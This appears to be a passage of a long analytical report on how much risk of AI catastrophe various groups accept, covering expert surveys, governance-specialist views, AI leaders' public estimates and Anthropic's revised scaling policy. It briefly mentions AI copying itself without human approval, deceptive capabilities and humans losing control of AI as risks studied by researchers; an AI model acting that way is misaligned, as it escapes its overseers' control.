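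This is good evidence against the idea that AI experts view AI more favourably mainly because they worry less about danger, at least for this mix of mostly ordinary scenarios. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the scales ran from "low risk" to "high risk" without probabilities, and each person's average combines scenarios as different as killer machines and AI that tells jokes. Some people may also have rated the risks as high because they already disliked AI. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts partly through their own contacts, and the experts were younger and much more often male than the public sample, which could explain some of the difference in weights.

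### When someone expects a 5% risk and wants speed

Many AI researchers believe that AI could have extremely bad outcomes and don't want its development to slow down. In the AI Impacts survey, 57.8% gave such outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 65.3% preferred the current speed or faster. These shares total 123.1%, so at least 23.1% of researchers hold both views if both figures are accurate for researchers as a whole. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 38%. The actual overlap is probably smaller, because Field's results suggest that people who want fast development tend to see less danger.

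A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and prefers the current speed of development doesn't necessarily accept a 5% risk. Her preference may depend on how she thinks a slowdown would change the risk, which the survey didn't measure.

| Risk if progress were slower | Risk at the current speed | What choosing the current speed reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | She accepts four extra percentage points to get the benefits sooner |
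| 4.5% | 5% | She accepts half a point to get the benefits sooner |
| 5% | 5% | Nothing about how much risk she accepts |
| 6% | 5% | Nothing, because the speed she prefers is also the safer one |

She comes close to accepting a 5% risk only in the top row. In the third row, she may even find a 5% risk scandalous but think that slowing down would only postpone it. In the bottom row, she could prefer speed because she thinks a pause could backfire, and Bostrom describes several ways this could happen. The question asked about humanity's future as a whole, so she could also prefer speed because she thinks AI will protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics.

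The speed question also covered the next five years, while the main extinction question had no end date. The respondents' combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2047. A respondent who placed most of the danger in the 2040s could have wanted faster progress until 2028 and a slowdown later. That respondent might also have expected governments to intervene. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

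Some researchers may think nobody has a real choice about whether AGI is built. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, and that those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If AGI is inevitable, no available option has zero risk, and a person can prefer one speed to another without finding the danger acceptable.

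Researchers can also want to reduce the danger in ways other than slowing development. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% said that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. By the same calculation as before, at least 35% wanted both more emphasis on safety and progress at the current speed or faster. Their support for that pace should not be taken to mean that they were content with the risk they expected.

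Some researchers may not take their own risk estimates seriously. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that researchers show much less concern in public than one would expect if half of them saw a 10% chance that their work would end in catastrophe. One commenter suspected that the stated probabilities mean very little, because people will give a number when surveyed without holding it as a considered belief. If so, researchers' preferred pace of development doesn't show that they tolerate the risk they stated, because they don't really believe the number. The median stayed at 5% in several versions of the question, which counts slightly against this explanation, but a group can give stable answers even if its members have thought very little about them.

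A researcher's preference for slower progress doesn't show the most risk they would accept, for the same reason that Australians' support for SARA's ten-year delay didn't.

To be consistent, a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and still prefers the current speed must doubt that slower progress would make the risk much lower, accept some extra risk for the sake of earlier benefits, or both. Many probably have that doubt, and others may accept the extra risk. Respondents did see a lot to gain from AI. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that they gave extremely good outcomes a mean probability of 23%, compared with 9% for extremely bad ones.

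A future survey could separate these explanations by asking each researcher to estimate the risk of catastrophe at the current pace of progress and at a much slower one, and to give the highest risk they would accept in return for the benefits they expect. It should also let them answer, as Field did, that nobody should ever build AGI. The answers would distinguish researchers who think a 5% risk is acceptable from those who think it is fifty times too high but don't think waiting would reduce it.

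## How governance specialists think tolerance should be set

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy how to choose and justify a limit on AI risk. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers did not ask anyone to name an acceptable level of risk.

Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to a network of AI experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished, though the paper's chart lists 55 who did not finish, which would make 171 participants. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the sample. Every question was optional, so the number of people rating each statement fell from about 160 for the early ones to about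 115 for the last ones.

The risk threshold, which combines the probability and severity of a harm, is closer to an individual's risk tolerance than the other kinds of threshold in the survey.

### What should a limit rest on?

Three ways of justifying a risk threshold had almost equal support: surveys of what experts consider acceptable (0.63 on average), limits from industries such as nuclear power and aviation (0.61), and weighing AI's harms against its benefits (0.59). Basing the threshold on the risks people seem to accept in activities such as driving scored −0.02.

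The experts were more likely divided on this statement than indifferent to it, even though its score was so close to zero. The paper lists the five statements with the most neutral answers and the five with the most "I don't know" answers, and this one is on neither list. So at least two thirds of the people who rated it must have taken a side, and the two sides roughly cancelled out.

The full statement of this option describes Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from behaviour, but one of the paper's charts shortens it to "people's preferences", which could be misread as listening to the public. The questionnaire offered surveys of experts as a basis for a threshold but not surveys of the public, so it doesn't show how much weight these experts would give to a result like SARA's.

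The other three methods may be about equally popular, but they can lead to very different limits, so endorsing all three would leave the limit largely undecided. The aviation standard allows roughly a 1 in 690,000 chance of extinction over 77 years. Jones's cost-benefit model, with a risk aversion of 2, allows 4.9%, about 34,000 times as much, in return for faster growth, and 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Nobody knows what limit expert opinion would produce, because apparently nobody has run the necessary survey. Schuett and colleagues had access to 166 suitable people but didn't ask them what limit they would set.

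### More than one limit

Respondents opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). They also wanted an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable (1.25), and a lower one, below which companies need no further safeguards (0.91). Between the two limits, they thought companies should keep adding safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Safety engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

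Suppose the upper limit for extinction is 0.1%, the lower limit is one in a million, and a company's new AI carries a 0.01% risk, or 800,000 expected deaths. A safeguard that halved the risk would save 400,000 lives in expectation, worth $4 trillion at the $10 million that US policymakers assign to a life. The company would have to adopt it at almost any price. A tolerance question measures the upper limit, but under this system we could infer little from that limit about how safe the AI would ultimately have to be.

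The experts were less sure that risk thresholds should be at least partly quantitative. That statement averaged 0.62, and nearly a third of respondents were neutral on it, more than on any other statement. They strongly supported examining an AI more closely before release if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but did not agree on whether to avoid a strict rule that would block its release (0.00).

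The specialists were more willing to stop work when an AI crosses a red line, meaning an ability so dangerous that no safeguard would make it acceptable. One proposed red line is an AI copying itself without human approval. Pausing development in such cases scored 1.27. The difference is probably because testers can check whether an AI is able to copy itself but can't observe a 0.1% chance of extinction.

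### Who should choose?

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| A panel including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents also said who should be consulted on thresholds. Support was strongest for academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The public came last, at 0.66. Some respondents warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

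Ranking affected people above the public makes sense for a biased hiring system, which harms some people far more than others. But extinction would affect everybody, so the two groups would be the same. The public's lack of technical knowledge is also a better reason not to ask them how large a risk is than not to ask them how much risk they would accept.

The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the survey, with six open-ended questions on its website. The 45 participants included well-known specialists such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed the importance of consulting the public. The OECD didn't ask how much risk participants would accept, and the group was too small and specialised to represent the public.

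### Can anyone tell whether an AI meets the limit?

The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest of the 98 statements. A company that expects its next system to carry a 2% risk, for example, has an obvious reason to argue for a 3% limit. A tolerance figure would start to restrict real products once an AI's permitted abilities depended on a risk threshold. Respondents from the private sector were neutral on whether they should (−0.08), while other respondents tended to agree (0.70), which hints at such a conflict.

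Respondents also worried that companies may understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). If a company reports a tenth of the true risk, a 0.1% limit allows a true risk of 1%. A stricter limit would give the company more reason to understate the risk. Outside checks would help more, and respondents preferred verification by accredited third parties (1.28) to companies assessing themselves (0.79).

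Even an honest company may not know the risk. Respondents agreed that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23). One participant in the consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". A safety margin would partly help, and respondents wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty (1.38). If estimates could be ten times too low, a company would have to show a risk of 0.01% to meet a 0.1% limit. But the right size for the margin is unknown, because nobody knows how far off estimates of extinction risk could be.

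Anna can keep her 0.1% limit however poor the estimates are, but she can't know whether a particular AI falls below it.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that the survey may therefore have implied that they are desirable. Some respondents doubted that thresholds are suitable, and others with the same doubts may have been among the about 50 people who quit the survey partway through.

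### Is a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable?

The study by MIT and the University of Queensland that Noetel co-wrote estimates risks but sets no limits on them. It was a Delphi study, in which experts read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds and can change their answers. Its 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

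The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies add no further safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimate for that risk fell to 12%.

In this study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy, so a catastrophe need not kill anyone. The thresholds are also far from equivalent. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35%, but they were using a much narrower definition, which required at least 800 million deaths.

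MIT says most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action to reduce it. The paper cites two American documents on dam safety for a similar statement. That label fits a million deaths better than financial losses, since single hurricanes have cost the United States more than $100 billion.

Nobody asked the experts what chance they would accept, so "intolerable" is the authors' judgment rather than a survey result. Many of the 188 authors also sat on the panel and presumably agree with that judgment, but their agreement would show only that their own limits are below 10%. The paper describes the 10% mark as a reference level for comparing risks and says that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

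Adding the percentages together would produce a meaningless total. Eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and may interact. For example, a plague designed with AI could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a sum would count it twice.

Treating the risks as independent doesn't work either. Eighteen independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). But a race between companies could make many of the risks worse at once, so the catastrophes might tend to happen together or not at all. If the categories overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The experts did not estimate the combined risk, and it can't be calculated from their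 separate answers.

### What would officials accept?

Only 12 people on that panel worked in government. No published survey appears to have asked serving legislators or officials for the highest probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept.

The closest evidence of governance specialists' views is a survey of 111 national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Most said the chance of AI causing a catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of world leadership in AI. The think tank's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* specifies that the catastrophe would result from humans losing control of AI.

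Survey respondents compare the risk they expect with the risk they would accept, which avoids the trouble with percentages and 1-in-X odds. But their answers don't show how high either risk is. Someone who expects a 10% risk and would accept 10% gives the same answer as someone who expects 0.1% and would accept 0.1%.

Combining "at" with "above" also makes the result hard to interpret, because a person whose limit equals the risk can still accept it. If 35% had answered "at" and 20% "above", the headline figure would be the same, but only one in five would think the danger too great. The stated benefit was leadership in AI, and people who wouldn't accept the risk for that might accept it to cure cancer. They might also think that giving up the lead would let a more reckless country take it.

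The respondents weren't a random sample of policymakers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 47% had worked for the Department of Defense and 36% for the State Department. Only 17%, or about 19 people, had experience in Congress or its support agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

Surveys of lawmakers and their staff have mostly covered what AI will do and who should regulate it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. This increased worry could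 explain the growing support for regulation, even if the level of risk officials would accept had not changed.

The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides want a mix of federal and state rules. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators to study how AI policy becomes partisan. Both topics can be addressed without taking a view on how much danger is acceptable.

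Many officials would struggle to name a limit. Across both years of the local survey, 52% of respondents did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which covered 108 British members of parliament, found that only 23% felt they understood what AI means for citizens and society. Officials' limits might be no firmer than the public's unless researchers briefed them first, as organisers of deliberative polls brief their participants.

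## What AI leaders' own risk estimates imply about their tolerance

No pollster appears to have asked the heads of AI companies how large a risk of catastrophe they would accept. Several of them have publicly estimated how likely a catastrophe is, and they continue to build AI. These estimates don't necessarily show how much risk they find acceptable. Someone who thinks AI has a 25% chance of ending in disaster, and builds it anyway, may not consider a 25% risk acceptable.

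Inferring that AI leaders accept a risk because they keep building AI follows Starr's method of inferring tolerance from behaviour. In one respect, the method suits them better than the public Starr studied, since they know about the danger and some have estimated its probability. But the inference holds only if the danger would disappear when they stopped, and they often expect others to build AI without them.

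### What they have said

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

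Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence with human goals. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

The table lists these statements alongside those of company heads and a board member. Amodei's quote comes from TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, Altman's from newellstreet's blog post *On AI Doom*, and Christiano's from Axios. Axios also reports Musk's figure but doesn't quote him.

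| Speaker | Date | Probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Not given | Up to 20% | Human extinction |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 2015 | "Probably" | "The end of the world" |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | September 2026 | No number | Permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" |
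| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% within ten years | AI kills "all humans" |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | September 2026 | No number, but possible in "the next few years" | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | September 2026 | No number, but possible by 2030 | AI kills "us all" |

Only three of the seven gave a percentage, and they did not all describe the same harm. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship that most people survive, so his 25% doesn't mean he is more pessimistic about extinction than Hubinger. Altman's remark sounds like a joke (he added that there would be great companies in the meantime), and he does not appear to have given a percentage since. Christiano expects humanity to lose control only if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment.

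The 10% and 25% figures also estimate the total risk that anyone's future AI causes a catastrophe, which no single company controls. Hubinger described the risk from existing models as low, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Anthropic's own assessment in August 2026 also found a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions.

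### One company's share of the risk

Suppose a company's leaders think the risk of extinction is 20% if the company takes part in building advanced AI and 21% if it drops out, because a less careful rival would take its place. Taking part lowers the risk by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. The leaders would take part whether they accepted no risk or a 50% risk, so we can't infer their tolerance from their choice.

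By taking part in AI development, leaders can reveal how much added risk they accept. If they thought the risk of catastrophe was 20% with their company and 5% without it, going ahead would show that they accept an extra 15 percentage points in return for whatever they hope to gain. It would show that they tolerate the full 20% only if they thought there would be no risk without their company.

Whether a company adds to the risk or reduces it depends on three quantities:

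- w: the chance that the company, rather than a rival, builds the first dangerous system
- d: how many percentage points safer its system would be than a rival's
- s: how many points its presence adds to the risk of every system by speeding up the race

Change in total risk = s − w × d

If the company has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and its system would carry an 18% risk compared with 21% for a rival's, then w × d is one percentage point. If the company also has no effect on the pace of the race, the total risk is 20%, as in the example above.

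Suppose that one more strong competitor makes every company hurry and skip some testing, so that every system becomes three points riskier. The total risk rises to 23%, two points higher than if the company had stayed out. Its leaders would be adding 160 million expected deaths, and if they understood this and went ahead, they would be accepting at least two extra points of risk for the sake of the benefits. The company's entry raises the total risk whenever it makes every system more than one point riskier. To offset a three-point increase, the company's AI would have to be nine points safer than its rivals'.

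Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. In the example, if the company doubled its chance of finishing first and thereby added two percentage points to everyone's risk, the total would return to 21% and its participation would not have reduced the risk.

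Amodei also describes a benefit that the formula leaves out, which he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If imitation made every rival's AI two points safer in the example, the total risk would fall by 1.3 points, because a rival still has a two-in-three chance of finishing first. With the three-point effect on the race included, the total would be 21.7%, still slightly higher than if the company had stayed out.

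Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between companies. Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. But nobody has measured how much safer this made the two companies' systems, or how much Anthropic has sped up the race. Anthropic's leaders have to estimate both, and they have reasons to think well of their own safety work and to play down their effect on the race.

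### When every company reasons this way

Coxon thinks this kind of reasoning has trapped Anthropic. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he describes its staff as locked in a race to be first because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Marks gives a similar explanation for why companies keep building AI, and also cites commercial pressure.

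If three companies each believe that their AI would be safer than the average of the other two, at least one of them is wrong. Even if all three judge their own effect correctly, decisions that look harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose the risk is 20% if all three continue and close to zero if all three stop, but no company could lower it by dropping out alone. None of the three reveals a tolerance for 20%, yet together they impose that risk on everyone. A government that could stop all three, and chose not to, would reveal more about its tolerance than any of the companies. (It might offer the same excuse, though, if it expected another country to carry on.)

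If the leaders find the total risk too high, they would presumably want everyone to slow down together, and many say they do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement across the industry, and Musk and Altman endorsed the call.

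These appeals are fairly good evidence that the leaders don't think the benefits justify the present risk. They would be better evidence if the leaders had given up more in making them. Anyone can favour a joint slowdown while expecting it never to happen, and OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic did commit to one step without waiting for others, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That makes its conduct easier to check but does not by itself slow AI development.

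A comparison between taking part and dropping out is also too generous to a company that could stay in the race but move more slowly or spend more on safety. If the total risk were 20% with the company at full speed, 21% without it and 18% with the company at a slower pace, choosing full speed would show that it tolerates two extra percentage points of risk.

The same reasoning applies to employees. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, but they may have the same tolerance for risk and disagree only about where they can do more good. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". That phrase fairly describes the marginal argument, and he answers that researchers could change the conditions if enough of them acted together.

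### Odds that depend on what people do

Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, as if AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make the risks very small.

A single forecast may not show this kind of dependence. Someone might expect a 5% risk if governments and companies act wisely and a 45% risk if they don't, and think the two equally likely. Their overall estimate would be 25%. They might build AI because they believe doing so raises the chance of wise choices from 50% to 60%, which would lower their overall estimate to 21%.

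But the 25% already allows for the chance that people choose well. So pointing out that the risk would be small if everyone did the right thing doesn't answer the concern, unless building AI makes people more likely to do the right thing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

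Amodei's reasons for continuing do suggest that he accepts some risk. He calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because of the benefits he expects, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. The concern about authoritarian states is a marginal argument and does not show that he tolerates any risk, but if the benefits are also a reason to continue, he must be willing to take some risk to get them. He need not accept 25%, because he wants to slow down first and thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He would have to tolerate only the risk he expects to remain after that work, and he has not said how large that is. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

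### Private gain and shared loss

The people who build AI may receive rewards that nobody else gets, while everyone shares the danger. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Someone who accepts a risk in exchange for part of such a fortune might refuse the same risk if the reward were the cures and longer lives described in surveys.

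AI leaders and their families would die in an extinction too, which gives them strong reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of what is at stake. At the official US value of a life, one extra percentage point of extinction risk costs each person $100,000. A selfish executive who stood to gain more than that would go ahead. (Very rich people would probably demand far more than $100,000, but some of them also stand to gain billions.) For eight billion people, the cost is $800 trillion, more than 500 times what Anthropic was worth at its sale. Even at a tenth of that value per life, to allow for lower incomes in most of the world, the cost would be more than 50 times the company's value.

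An AI executive's conduct is still evidence of the risk they tolerate when their motive is private gain. An executive who knowingly adds two percentage points of catastrophe risk for money accepts that risk on behalf of everyone else as well. But the figure reflects a trade for private gain, so it can't be used as the executive's answer to a survey question about curing cancer, or as a guide to what the public should accept.

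Money may also explain less of leaders' tolerance for risk than it seems to. In Jones's models, people who are already rich should accept less risk in exchange for more wealth. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Leaders could also be motivated by influence, scientific curiosity or the wish to be first, and an outsider can't tell from their conduct how much each matters.

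### Are the estimates sincere?

If leaders exaggerate the danger, their public estimates overstate the risk they knowingly accept. An executive who says 25% but privately believes 1% accepts at most a 1% risk by going ahead. According to Axios, critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

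Coxon claims instead that AI leaders understate the risk in public. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If an executive says 10% but believes 30%, the tolerance implied by the public estimate is too low.

Coxon's account is only one person's, but the charge of hype doesn't fit the September statements well. Coxon had just given up his job. Weeks before his employer planned to sell shares, Hubinger said the company had no plan for the central safety problem and was not clearly on track to find one. It is hard to see how that admission would attract investors, even if a warning that a product will be extremely powerful might. Most Americans also seem to reject the charge. In a Politico poll that month, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority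 of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

Someone who sincerely gives a rough estimate of 10% to express deep uncertainty may not have decided to accept a one-in-ten risk. But a company head who gives the public a number should expect to be asked how it fits with the decision to continue, and saying that the number was imprecise doesn't answer that question if the true figure might be 3% or 30%.

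### Dangers that AI might remove

AI might also prevent catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development in a pandemic. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. If both estimates are right, AI does not increase the total risk of extinction, and supporting it requires no tolerance for extra risk.

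The argument is much weaker for people who give estimates of 10% or 20%. Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes including AI, at 6%. An AI that eliminated all of that risk would offset less than a third of a 20% risk. To justify a risk that high by the dangers AI removes, a leader would have to think the risk to humanity without AI was far higher than these experts estimated.

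On Bostrom's person-affecting view, death from disease and old age is a large enough danger to balance a 20% risk. But someone who relies on this argument is accepting a risk of extinction in return for longer lives, which is what a trade-off question measures.

### People who named a limit

Aaronson is one of the few people in the field to have stated their risk tolerance outright. His "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 2%.

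Some readers mistook his Faust parameter for his estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. He gave a separate 2% estimate for extinction only afterwards, and the two figures match but have different meanings. If his estimate rose to 10%, his Faust parameter could stay at 2%, and he would have a reason to oppose going ahead. As it was, he favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution.

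Half of SARA's respondents refused a risk half as large as Aaronson's limit, even in exchange for longer lives and a solution to climate change. Aaronson would accept the risk in exchange for knowledge, which he may value more than most people do. His figure is one person's rough upper limit from 2023, so we can infer little from it about what other AI researchers would accept.

Aaronson's job at the time also illustrates how little one can infer from where a person works. Friends in the San Francisco Bay Area asked him how he could defend OpenAI's existence, given that it had helped draw Google into a race. But they were also delighted that he worked on safety there and urged him to continue.

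A commenter on Häggström's blog wrote that they would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk of extinction from superintelligence and would seriously consider 20%. The reply was that most people would find such a calculation crazy, and that somebody should at least ask their permission.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI companies are gambling with the lives of people who never consented. If he is right, a leader's willingness to accept a risk personally, however sincere, doesn't give them the right to impose it on eight billion others, whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

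The objection is weak against a company that really lowers the risk from 21% to 20%, because anyone already facing the higher risk would presumably agree to the change. It is much stronger against the companies as a group, and against the governments that let them continue, because nobody asked the public whether the race should happen. A company that cites its rivals in its defense must also show that its own presence doesn't make the race more dangerous.

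### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risk, relying on the difference between total and marginal risk. It had previously promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", which in practice meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that promise. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommended for the whole industry but would not commit to alone.

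Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. One executive told Time, in a remark Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Neither version of Anthropic's policy gave a number for acceptable risk. Suppose its limit was 1%, its next model carried a 2% risk, and pausing would let a rival release a model with a 3% risk. The old promise would have required Anthropic to pause, but the new policy allows it to go ahead on the grounds that the world is safer if it does. Outsiders can therefore infer less about Anthropic's tolerance from its conduct than before, because it can now release a model that it considers too dangerous in absolute terms.

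Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. This ambiguity left it with a weak case for persuading others to act. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. And a single company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards, since a report by the research institute RAND described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

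Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They were unhappy about the change at first but came to think it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise that the company would not have kept. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a more credible warning to the world than a published report.

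According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. The promise it dropped had always had an exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic later widened to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic had let many people believe the promise was firm, and when it dropped the promise, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

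In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make the marginal risk small. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. If Anthropic admitted a high risk in a report and defended taking it, that would come closest to a company stating its risk tolerance. But Anthropic assesses its own risk, and it doesn't have to state a maximum acceptable level as long as it rates the risk from its models as low.

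### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people, including several Nobel laureates, signed within a week.

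Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length on the day it took effect, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The complaint that the change weakened Anthropic's pledges is fairer. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but loosened its commitments about future ones.

The charge that Anthropic is racing to create a danger it warns about is another version of the inference from conduct. Anthropic's best defence is the marginal argument that its presence makes the outcome safer. The statement contains no estimate of whether that is true, but its signatories don't need to prove that Anthropic accepts a 25% risk. If Anthropic has added more risk by speeding up the race than its safety work has removed, it is increasing the danger, whatever its leaders would say in a survey.

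The list of signatories doesn't show how much risk each of them would accept. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed, and so did Thomas Dietterich, who had complained of an "AI-doomer" perspective in the AI Impacts survey. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also names as a signatory Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People can sign because they think the danger is enormous, because they think Anthropic exaggerates it, or because they don't want one company to have so much power.

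One promise in the February policy could provide a better test of Anthropic's risk tolerance than anything the company has done so far. If Anthropic develops a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay further development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is "contained". It could not then justify a dangerous release by pointing to a more dangerous rival, so any risk it took would be one it had chosen to accept. But the promise lapses once Anthropic itself judges that it no longer has a significant lead.

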